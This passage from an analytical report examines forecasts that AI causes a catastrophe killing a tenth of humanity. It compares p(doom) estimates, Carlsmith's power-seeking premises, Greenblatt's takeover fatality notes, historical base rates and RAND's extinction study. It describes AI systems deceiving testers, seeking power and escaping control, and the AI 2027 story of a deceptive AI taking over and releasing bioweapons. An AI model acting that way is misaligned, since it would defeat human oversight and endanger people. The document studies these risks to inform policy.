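Only Hubinger's statement has a definite implication for the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity. Anyone who accepts his figure for human extinction must also put the chance of this smaller catastrophe above 10% by 2036. LEAP's median expert gave 2% by 2050. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Hubinger as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger uses "we" for the belief that this could happen, but presents the 10% as his personal view.

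This statement is clear, but Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, first quotes it correctly and then describes it as a forecast for 2030. That change raises the implied risk from about 1% a year to about 2.4% a year, because the same 10% chance then covers only the time to the end of 2030 instead of ten years.

Christiano has warned about losing control to AI, which doesn't necessarily mean mass death. In September he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* in Forbes Australia. To turn that into a forecast of mass death, we would need a number for "high risk" and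 another for the chance that a takeover kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Christiano gave neither in that remark, and people use "high risk" for anything from a few percent to more than half.

Amodei's 25% often appears in lists of extinction estimates, but his wording does not require extinction. His earlier estimate of 10–25%, as quoted in *An International Agreement*, was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". A permanent dictatorship would surely meet that description, and perhaps a global economic collapse would too. Shendruk nevertheless lists the 10–25% in a table of extinction probabilities, beside Eliezer Yudkowsky's figure of over 95%.

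Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gave a p(doom) of 10–20% in August 2026. According to Scribner, he also told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, agrees that any number is a wild guess, but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

A list of such estimates is not a representative sample of informed opinion, because journalists and campaigners collect figures from famous people and people with striking views, and someone who thinks the chance is 1% has little reason to announce it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists eleven people with estimates from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Ten of them gave estimates of 10% or higher, counting the top of any range, compared with roughly half or fewer of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey.

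### A hunch with a percent sign

Critics object that no calculation supports any of these numbers. A probability can be based on a frequency, as the risk of dying in a plane crash is based on a century of flights. It can also come from a well-tested model, as weather forecasts do, or from a forecaster who has been successful on similar questions. A forecast of extinction by AI is based on none of these.

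The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Shendruk, argue that forecasters have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" to make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". On this view, averaging many hunches doesn't help, because it only combines many baseless numbers into one. The AI Impacts survey itself reports signs that its respondents "are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we ask".

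Most of this seems right. People who have all read the same few arguments about AI probably share many errors, as AI models trained on the same texts do, and averaging their estimates doesn't remove those errors. But Shendruk goes too far in suggesting that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's. On the questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by 2025, experts and superforecasters did far better than educated members of the public. That is some reason to consider their arguments, though it doesn't prove they have any skill at predicting extinction.

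Harford, an economist who writes about forecasting and statistics, objects instead that even a correct number might not be much use. He describes planners at a large maker of mainframe computers who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their total could have been exactly right and still been little help, because they hadn't considered that the demand would be for laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe was 5% would still not know whether to guard laboratories, missile systems or data centers.

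Harford also suspects that many people state a p(doom) to get attention or make conversation. Shendruk suspects that talk of extinction benefits the AI industry by drawing attention away from the harm AI already does. She cites a database of more than 1,600 reported incidents, including one in which scammers used deepfakes to take almost $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a similar criticism, that speculation about the future distracts from discrimination and from threats to privacy and workers' rights.

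Commercial motives could well explain some statements by executives. They are a poor explanation for the warnings from Hinton, who left Google in 2023, or from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on the day of Hubinger's post and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". An estimate could also still be accurate even if it distracts people.

### Why decisions need a probability anyway

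People who defend the estimates usually accept that they are subjective. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that an objective probability of doom can't be obtained, but that even subjective estimates are important inputs for setting priorities. As Saeri and colleagues note, the international risk management standard, ISO 31000, advises organizations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood, which requires some idea of how likely each one is.

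Declining to give a number doesn't avoid the problem, because the decision itself then implies one. The Lancet commission's method shows how. Suppose it had ranked AI by expected health loss alone, as it did the threats below the top two. If each of 800 million deaths cost 40 years of healthy life, which is roughly right for people of average age, an AI-caused catastrophe would cost 32 billion DALYs. Suppose also that good policy could prevent it entirely. The threat would then reach the commission's cutoff of one billion DALYs if its probability were at least

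1 billion ÷ 32 billion ≈ 3%

A commission that refused to estimate the probability would still, in effect, be judging whether it was at least 3% when it decided whether to put AI on the list. LeCun's comparison with nuclear war also shows how hard it is to avoid judging the probability, since "a lot less likely" is itself a claim about it. Anyone who calls extinction a distraction from present harm is assuming that it is improbable enough to deserve less attention.

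Critics reasonably reply that writing down an invented number doesn't make the decision better informed. In the example, AI would stay off the list under the superforecasters' 2% but go on it under LEAP's 5% or the tournament experts' 12%, so the decision depends on the choice of estimate. A precise figure may also do harm if it leads a government to overestimate how much it knows.

The best compromise is probably to ask how likely the catastrophe would have to be to justify a given measure, and then whether a sensible person could believe it is that likely. The exact number hardly matters for a precaution with few drawbacks, because almost anyone's estimate may be high enough to justify it. It matters a great deal for a measure with large drawbacks, such as stopping AI development for years, and the critics' doubts about the evidence are then a much stronger objection.

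### Which forecasts the objection hits hardest

The objection is strongest against a personal p(doom) that lacks a deadline or a defined event. Nobody could say in 2040 whether Amodei's 25% had been a good estimate, even if everyone agreed about what had happened by then. Hubinger's statement is easier to test, because ten years of survival would count slightly against it, but one outcome can't settle whether a 10% estimate was right.

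The AI Impacts survey asked about a more clearly defined event and had many more respondents, but their answers depend too heavily on the wording of the questions to reflect settled opinions. LEAP and the 2022 tournament defined the event exactly, set dates and collected written reasons. Other people can check those reasons for mistakes long before 2100, which they couldn't do with a bare number, although checking them can't show that the probability is right.

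The objection that the numbers mean little is weakest for forecasts of smaller disasters in the next few years. Harford, who is skeptical of p(doom), sees some merit in AIRO's questions about the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, because the world will soon learn the answers. A forecaster who keeps predicting disasters that don't happen deserves less trust about larger ones. That test is weaker if Yudkowsky is right that an AI able to kill hundreds of millions would usually kill everyone.

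Comparisons can also be more reliable than the probabilities behind them. If LEAP's experts exaggerate every risk threefold, their 5% for 2100 is far too high, but their view that rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely as slow progress is unaffected. A constant exaggeration also cancels in the ratio of the probability by 2050 to the probability by 2100, so it doesn't distort timing. It doesn't cancel if the exaggeration is greater for later dates. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the long range. If those forecasts were exaggerated, their total probabilities would be too high and their dates for a catastrophe too late.

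## Models that break the catastrophe into steps

Most forecasters in the surveys and tournaments judged the whole catastrophe at once. A forecaster can instead list conditions that must all hold, estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiply. With three conditions, the formula is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Breaking the catastrophe into steps lets two people whose total probabilities differ find the step where they disagree, which they can't do by comparing one p(doom) with another.

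### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used this method to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered a single route, in which people build AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended and then lose control of them. In this scenario, the systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and understand how power over people would help those plans succeed.

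The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters about the same premises. Carlsmith reported their final answers, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Each running total in the table is the product of the probabilities for all steps so far.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Running total | Superforecasters | Running total |
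|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Some seek power and do over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
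| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith had doubts about the second premise because collections of narrow, specialized systems could do most of the work. On the third, he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. But a system might deceive its testers, or be so profitable that someone uses it despite the danger. On the fourth, he expected smaller failures to come first and prompt some response, though perhaps not from the least careful developers. The fifth is a big jump from the fourth, since $1 trillion in damage is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused.

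He added a percentage point or two for cases that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. He said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and that entering low or high values at every step gave totals from 1% to 40%.

Twelve other reviewers of the report disagreed even more widely, with totals from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and half were at 2% or below. The lowest total came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the third premise a 0.1% chance.

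### Where the superforecasters disagreed

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about each of the first three premises. Their estimates of the chance that the first four all hold are close, at 14% for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters. Nearly all of their disagreement about control comes from the fifth premise, to which Carlsmith gave 40% and the superforecasters 5%. The superforecasters found it fairly plausible that power-seeking AI would do a trillion dollars of damage, but thought people would almost certainly contain it. In the 2023 follow-up to the tournament, the skeptics and the concerned participants divided in much the same way, agreeing about what AI would be able to do but not about what would follow.

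The sixth step accounts for the rest. It concerns how bad a future run by AI systems would be, which Carlsmith points out is largely a moral question. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe defined by its death toll, the model would instead need the chance that the loss of control kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

When Good Judgment asked the superforecasters directly for the chance of the whole sequence, they gave 1%, five times the product of their median estimates for the steps. Part of the gap may arise because the product of medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' individual products. But the gap also suggests that the same people can arrive at a higher probability when they estimate the whole sequence at once than when they estimate each step.

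The forecasting group Samotsvety discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over several weekly meetings. Eli Lifland, one of its founders, had expected a lot of skepticism, but almost everyone gave at least a 5% chance of disempowerment by 2070, and many gave 10% or more. The group didn't publish figures for each premise. A later survey of its members (Samotsvety, 2022) put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, with individual forecasts ranging from 3% to 91.5%. The five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining gave 14%. That is far above the superforecasters' 1%, although the later deadline explains some of the difference.

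### How the steps shape the answer

Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, and six at 60% multiply to 5%. Few people could explain why a vague claim about the 2060s deserves 80% rather than 60%, yet the choice changes the result more than fivefold. A skeptic can also always find more steps, which lowers the total further. Ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the resulting error the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to write 97% beside any claim about the future, so an argument with more steps tends to get a lower total, even when the extra steps add no real doubt. They also find it hard to imagine properly that the earlier steps have come true. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that controlling AI is hard, in which case each of six steps has a 90% chance, and a 50% chance that it is easy, in which case each has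 a 30% chance. Viewed separately, every step has a 60% chance. A careless forecaster multiplies these and gets 5%, but the right answer is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 27%

Once the first few steps have happened, the hard world is much more likely, so the probability assigned to each later step should be far higher than 60%.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares called Carlsmith's 5% estimate "much too low". He preferred a model with three steps and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He also thought that survival, not catastrophe, requires many things to go right. If survival required six successes, each with an 80% chance, the probability of survival would be 26% and that of catastrophe 74%.

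Carlsmith had anticipated some of this and tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gave about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check because he was already used to his longer version. He defended the method in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, arguing that refusing to split up a claim can hide how many things have to happen for it to be true.

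Both sides have a point, and the number of steps in a chain doesn't by itself show whether its estimate is sound. A better test is to write one chain that ends in catastrophe and another that ends in safety, each covering every way of reaching its outcome. The two totals should add up to 100%. If they come to 5% and 26%, the forecaster has given some steps too low a probability or left out some routes.

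### Routes outside the chain

A single chain of steps can also miss other routes to the same result. Carlsmith deliberately excluded scenarios in which people use AI to seize power or do harm, and those in which AI systems cause disaster without seeking power. His total is therefore a lower bound on existential risk from AI.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces six routes from a hazard to harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Chin gives no probabilities, but if each route independently had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 11%. Routes other than loss of control matter more for a death toll than for disempowerment, because an engineered pathogen could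 kill a tenth of humanity even if no AI system pursued goals of its own.

A forecaster can include other routes by adding branches. In a 2024 exercise, Samotsvety estimated the chance that AI would cause more than a million deaths in any one of the next ten years. One member gave a 40% chance that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, would arrive in that time. The member then put the chance of such a death toll at 70% with superintelligence and 20% without it:

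0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%

Of this 40%, 12 percentage points come from futures without superintelligence, mainly through AI-powered war or misuse. A model whose first step is superintelligence would leave these futures out. The member's estimate was the highest of six, the lowest was 1%, and the group's combined figure was 10%. A million deaths is also far below this report's threshold of a tenth of humanity.

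### Takeover without mass death

Carlsmith notes that an AI system could gain much of its influence peacefully, for example by selling useful services. A forecaster therefore also needs to estimate how likely an AI takeover is to kill at least a tenth of humanity.

In 2023, Paul Christiano estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. Takeovers account for 11 points of the 20%. The other 9 come from causes such as more destructive war or terrorism, either as a direct result of AI or during the upheaval that follows its arrival. Christiano warned that his numbers are very rough and change from day to day.

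His 20% is close to a minimum for the death of a tenth of humanity, since any event that kills most people also kills a tenth. It isn't a strict minimum, because he allowed ten years instead of five and set no deadline of 2100. Much of the 9% from war and terrorism may also not count if a question includes only deaths "directly caused by AI".

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research considers what happens after a takeover. He agrees that AI systems with complete power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of covering the planet with industry. But he estimates that sparing people would use less than a billionth of the resources that such systems could eventually reach, so even a very slight preference for human survival could be enough. The systems might have picked up that preference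 in training, or they might expect someone else, such as an alien civilization they meet later, to reward them for sparing people.

Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that such a motive exists and is sufficient. It would protect people less during the takeover, when killing many of them might help the AI to win. A weaker AI could be more dangerous here, because it would find it harder to win without mass killing. Overall, he expects a takeover to kill about half of humanity on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. A commenter on the post gave only a 10–15% chance that the AI would care about people even a little, which implies much lower odds of survival.

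An average death toll of 50% doesn't mean a 50% chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies. Let p be that chance. The average is highest if everyone dies whenever the toll reaches a tenth, and just under a tenth die otherwise. So p must satisfy

p × 100% + (1 − p) × 10% ≥ 50%

which makes p at least 44%. It could be close to 100% if most takeovers killed about half of humanity. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths nearer to 50% than to 99%.

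Applied to Samotsvety's 25% chance of takeover, this gives an 11% to 25% chance that AI takes over and kills at least a tenth of humanity. Even the lower figure may be too high for a five-year window, because Greenblatt counts extinctions up to 300 years after the takeover, and an expanding industry might kill people slowly. Neither figure includes deaths from war and terrorism without a takeover. An estimate of takeover risk therefore overstates the risk of mass death by counting takeovers that kill fewer people, and understates it by leaving out deaths without a takeover. These errors nearly cancel in Christiano's figures but may not in other people's.

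### Looking for events that would change the estimate

None of these models shows which events forecasters should watch for in the next few years. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) took up that problem in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each which plausible events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100. A conditional tree starts from a forecaster's present estimate and branches at each event, showing what the estimate would become if the event happened and if it didn't.

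The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions and asked eight superforecasters to rate them. As with the cruxes in the 2023 follow-up to the tournament, a question scores well if its answer is likely to change the forecaster's mind a lot. The table lists the highest-scoring questions, with scores as a percentage of the most a forecaster could learn from any question.

| Event | Deadline | Score |
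|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or free movement | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the main technique behind today's AI, keeps growing fast | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers try to disable an AI because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 2030 | 1.37% |

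The second question has precise thresholds, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year, or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. The best of the popular AI questions that McCaslin and colleagues took from forecasting sites scored only 0.28%. Among questions with answers by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

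The exact ratio is unreliable because there were only eight raters, but the gap is large enough to suggest that forecasting sites mostly ask about the wrong things. Their popular questions were more often about AI progress and less often about harm than the experts' questions. The scores are also low, and even the best question would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. That question is also a poor early warning, because large-scale deaths with no effective response would already be a disaster. The question about lost freedoms is more useful because it will be answered by 2030 and governments could still act on the answer.

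Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* put some of these questions to traders. It gave a 66% chance that AI reduces the population below 5,000 if there is an AI catastrophe before 2050 and the response is insufficient, and 4% otherwise. Almost nobody traded on it, and the prices are hard to reconcile. The chance was 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking AI and 13% if they don't, but 13% if deep learning revenue keeps doubling and 5% if it doesn't. The overall chance has to lie within both ranges, so it can only be 13%, which would mean that developers will certainly never shut down a power-seeking AI.

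### A chain with dates

The models above include little information about when each step happens. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives dates for all the steps. Its authors include Lifland, Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

In the story, a fictional American company uses AI to automate its own research during 2027, so that each model speeds up work on the next. China steals one of the models, and the two countries race. In the fall, the company's staff find signs that their newest system is deceiving them, and in October a committee must decide whether to keep using it. The story then splits into two endings.

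In the catastrophic ending, the committee carries on. The system designs a successor that is loyal to AI instead of people, and this successor wins the trust of the government and the military. It reaches a sham peace with its Chinese counterpart, and the two countries hand over more and more control while robot factories spread. In mid-2030, the AI decides people are in the way. It secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. In the other ending, the committee slows down, researchers build systems they can understand better, and humanity survives, though a small group ends up with enormous power.

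The first ending would easily count as an AI-caused catastrophe, but its 2030 date is not a forecast. Suppose the story has ten turning points and takes the most likely option at each, with a 70% chance each time. The whole path has only about a 3% chance, even if no other path is more likely. Vivid details make this harder to notice because they make a story feel more believable while lowering its probability.

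The low probability of the exact story is also a poor reason to think its outcome is unlikely. Many other paths could end in mass death, with a different company, year or weapon, and the total risk is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths. Nobody can work out that total from a single story, or how likely the committee is to choose one way or the other.

A scenario can still make a disputed step easier to argue about. In his review of Carlsmith's report, Kokotajlo gave the fifth premise a probability of 95%, while the superforecasters gave it 5%. *AI 2027* describes how a failure of control might grow until nobody can reverse it, mostly because people keep handing over authority to a system that seems to serve them well. A skeptic can reply that generals wouldn't hand over so much so quickly, or that biological weapons wouldn't work so well, and such specific objections are more useful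 than a disagreement over probabilities alone.

The early dates are also easy to check, and the authors have already revised their forecasts for advanced AI more than once. If AI automates research on schedule, that would support the first half of the story, but it would be much weaker evidence about the committee's decision and weaker still about what the AI does in 2030.

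## What history and physical limits say about killing a tenth of humanity

Anyone estimating the probability of the mass death that ends a scenario like *AI 2027* needs some idea of how hard it is to kill a tenth of humanity. At most two disasters in recorded history have done so, and the evidence for both is shaky.

In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters. In *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*, Fabiano (2023) checked the largest epidemics against specialist research and mostly found lower figures. The table combines their ranges. Some of these events lasted longer than five years, so the last column shows the share that would fall within five years if the deaths were spread evenly.

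| Event | Years | Share of humanity killed | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1346–1353 | 5–27% | 3–17% |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–549 | 0.6–15% | Under 1% to 8% |
| An Lushan Rebellion, China | 755–763 | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 1918 flu | 1918–1920 | 0.9–5.3% | 0.9–5.3% |
| COVID-19, to April 2022 | 2019–2022 | 0.08–0.26% | 0.08–0.26% |

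Fabiano's best guess is that the Black Death killed about 10% of the world's population. A third of Europeans would have been 5.5% of the world's population, and the same death rate in the Middle East and North Africa adds 1.5%. China adds 3% if its death rate was half of Europe's, but almost no records of the plague survive from Asia. So whether the deadliest disaster on record killed a tenth of humanity depends on a guess about China. The five-year figure in the table is probably too low, since most of the European deaths came between 1347 and 1351.

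The case that the Plague of Justinian killed a tenth of humanity is weaker. One expert estimates that it killed 20% of Constantinople, the worst-hit city. Fabiano applied that rate to every region the plague reached, which together held about a fifth of humanity, and still got only 4% of the world's population.

Epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas killed some 90% of the indigenous population, according to Gavi's *History's Seven Deadliest Plagues*, but they took decades. The worst single outbreak on Steinhardt's list, in the 1540s, killed 1.7% of humanity. Genetic studies suggest even larger losses tens of thousands of years ago, but these took hundreds of generations.

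### A yearly rate

Steinhardt counted 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, or about 2% a year. Above that size, events ten times as deadly are roughly ten times as rare, which gives 0.2% a year for the death of a tenth of humanity. Over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.002)⁷⁴ ≈ 14%

Counting only the events that may have reached 10% gives lower figures.

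| Reading of the record | Rate per year | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's curve | 0.2% | 14% |
| Two events in 2,000 years | 0.1% | 7% |
| One event, the Black Death | 0.05% | 4% |
| No event | 0.025% | 2% |

The last row counts half an event instead of none, a common correction, because 2,000 years without a disaster can't show that one is impossible. Steinhardt's curve predicts about one such event since 1500, and there has been none. This is a weak objection, because even if the curve is right, there would be none about a third of the time. A stronger objection is that Steinhardt allowed ten years for the deaths instead of five, which makes 14% somewhat too high for the five-year definition.

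The rate may also have changed. Steinhardt's list includes nothing after 1945, and better food production has probably made great famines permanently rarer. Steinhardt is less confident about the decline in major wars, which he attributes to American dominance and thinks may be ending.

The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 9%, and LEAP's experts put it at 10%. Both figures fall within this historical range. But the record can't show how much of that risk to assign to AI, because AI caused none of these events. The highest reading of the record gives 14%, so a forecaster who gives AI alone more than that expects it to be more dangerous than all past threats to humanity combined.

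### Starting from history, then adjusting

Freitas-Groff (2023) explains in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* that many forecasters start from such rates because research on decision-making suggests people usually predict better from the frequency of similar events than from the details of a particular case. The best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's research typically began with a base rate and then adjusted it.

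Bridget Williams reports that teams in the 2022 tournament most often put the historical rate of natural pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. Several teams noted that this implied a 20% to 24% chance of one by 2100. Most forecasters then gave lower estimates, citing vaccines, antibiotics and better hygiene. For most questions about biological weapons, they started from a base rate of zero because they counted only attacks that had caused the required number of deaths, and found none.

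The obvious difficulty is choosing the similar events. Critics call the resulting argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can answer with a different set of precedents. Freitas-Groff defends the method as a starting point, but his results show how much the choice matters. These are his average estimates of the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within fifty years:

| If superhuman AI resembles | Chance of extinction |
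|---|---|
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| The arrival of a more intelligent species | 6.7% |

The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest. The figure for inventions comes largely from the method, which again counts half an extinction because none has ever happened. If the list has ten threatening inventions, the result is 0.5 ÷ 11, or 4.5%. If it has a hundred, the result is 0.5%, and nobody can say objectively how many belong on it.

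The concerned participants in the 2023 follow-up to the tournament started by comparing AI to a new species. According to Steinhardt, 79% of mammal species weighing more than a tonne died out between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, and humans were probably a major cause. But hunting took millennia to wipe out many of them. If the comparison holds, it is a reason to expect humans to lose their dominance eventually, but hardly any reason to expect a tenth of humanity to die within five years.

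Others object that most of history has no bearing on new technology. *Extinction of the human species* points out that the most powerful weapons date only from the last century, and that further breakthroughs will probably produce worse ones. The relevant record is therefore short, so the lack of a catastrophe in it is weak evidence of safety. With a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, the world would still have had a 44% chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without one. Highly capable AI is much newer, and even with a 10% yearly risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through four years without one would be about two in three.

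Steinhardt takes a position between these two. In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, another version of his essay, he argues that novelty alone is no reason for alarm, because many technologies have appeared and none has yet caused a disaster on this scale. He looks instead at what the deadliest catastrophes had in common. Most were caused by natural events that were large from the start, organisms that multiplied, or groups of people who coordinated to gain land or power. AI systems can copy themselves, adapt and work together, so they share features with the last two causes.

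On this basis he expects AI to add 10 percentage points to a historical risk of 5% over 25 years. The 10 points are his own judgment and don't follow from the data. His way of using history still seems better than applying the old rate unchanged or ignoring it, because other people can check whether AI has the features he lists.

### Four ways to reach 800 million deaths

A pandemic is the only route that may have killed a tenth of humanity before. The share of humanity it kills is the share infected multiplied by the share of those infected who die, so a disease that infected half of humanity and killed a fifth of the infected would kill 10%. That is plausible for an engineered pathogen, although the tournament's forecasters disagreed about how hard it would be to make one lethal and contagious enough. Many also doubted that a government would want a weapon it couldn't aim. To cause such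 a pandemic, AI would have to give the necessary skill to people who want mass death but now lack the means, or release a pathogen itself.

A large nuclear war could also kill more than 800 million people, mostly through hunger. Climate scientists who model a full-scale war between the US and Russia expect smoke from burning cities to block sunlight and ruin harvests for years, causing billions of famine deaths. The toll depends heavily on how much smoke rises and whether countries keep trading food. Governments already have the weapons, so AI would only have to help start the war, and people have come close to doing that without it. President Kennedy put the chances of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "between one in three and even", according to HuffPost.

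The failure of power, water and transport systems is a less likely way to reach this toll. The entire US population is less than half of 800 million, so several very large countries would have to lose essential services at once. The outages would also have to last for months, because people can ration supplies and repair equipment. The deadliest famine on Steinhardt's list killed 1.7% of humanity, and it happened in medieval times, when the world was far worse at moving food. AI would have to keep preventing repairs across many different national systems, which seems hard unless a war or pandemic had already removed the repair workers.

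AI systems using drones or other machines would have to kill an average of about 440,000 people a day to kill a tenth of humanity in five years, about fourteen times the average rate of the Second World War. No existing force of machines could do this, so the AI systems would first need factories, or control over governments and armies. With such control, they might not need advanced weapons. The Khmer Rouge government killed roughly a fifth of Cambodia's people in under four years, largely through starvation, overwork and execution.

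### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND, an American research organization, examined similar routes in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and gave no probability.

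The team considered three scenarios. In the first, AI causes a nuclear war because a government has given it a role in launch decisions, or because it deceives the people in charge or takes control of the weapons. The team found no plausible way for this to cause extinction. Even if all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads exploded, they would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs and could not contaminate all farmland.

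In the second scenario, AI creates and spreads pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and isolated communities would try to keep it out. To kill everyone, an AI would also have to reach these survivors after the society that maintained its machines had collapsed. The team concluded that it "cannot rule out the possibility".

The third scenario is the deliberate release of gases that warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers called this a true extinction threat but were unsure how AI would be instrumental in it. They also noted that an attacker might combine several methods, so no single method would have to kill everyone.

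They concluded that extinction is not plausible in these scenarios unless someone intends it, and that even then the obstacles are large. They named four things an AI would need to cause extinction. The table compares these, and the difficulty of reaching every survivor, with what killing 10% of humanity would require.

| Obstacle to extinction | At a tenth of humanity |
|---|---|
| AI must aim to cause extinction | Falls away: an accident or another aim could be enough |
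| AI must control physical systems | Remains for direct killing, but a war needs only a deceived leader |
| AI must persuade people and hide its actions | Remains, but perhaps only briefly |
| AI must keep running without people | Mostly falls away: most people are still alive |
| Someone must reach scattered survivors | Falls away: nine in ten people can survive |

Lowering the threshold from extinction to a tenth of humanity almost reverses the order of the three scenarios. Nuclear war, the least likely of the three to cause extinction, becomes one of the easiest ways to kill a tenth of humanity, because the weapons exist and the war could start by mistake. The warming gases become less relevant, since someone would have to make them in secret on an industrial scale, and the oceans would delay much of the warming, so many of the deaths might fall outside any five-year period. RAND's study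 therefore offers some reassurance about extinction but very little about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, thinks even the reassurance about extinction is unjustified. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, it objects that a superhuman AI wouldn't have to choose from RAND's three methods. It also argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, with nine million people, surrendered to Germany after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150, about 0.01% of the population. The Observatory argues that an AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. One reader replied that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the Observatory should have described a strategy such an AI could use.

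The point about control is a good objection to RAND's conclusion, but it doesn't necessarily make the death of a tenth of humanity within five years more likely, because an AI that can win by killing 0.01% of people has no military need to kill 10%.

### Epidemics that people cause with AI's help

RAND's team asked what was possible, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) gives probabilities for one route. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The respondents then repeated the estimate under each of 13 assumptions about what AI could do, and for some of these with safeguards in place. The table shows the experts' median estimates.

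| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

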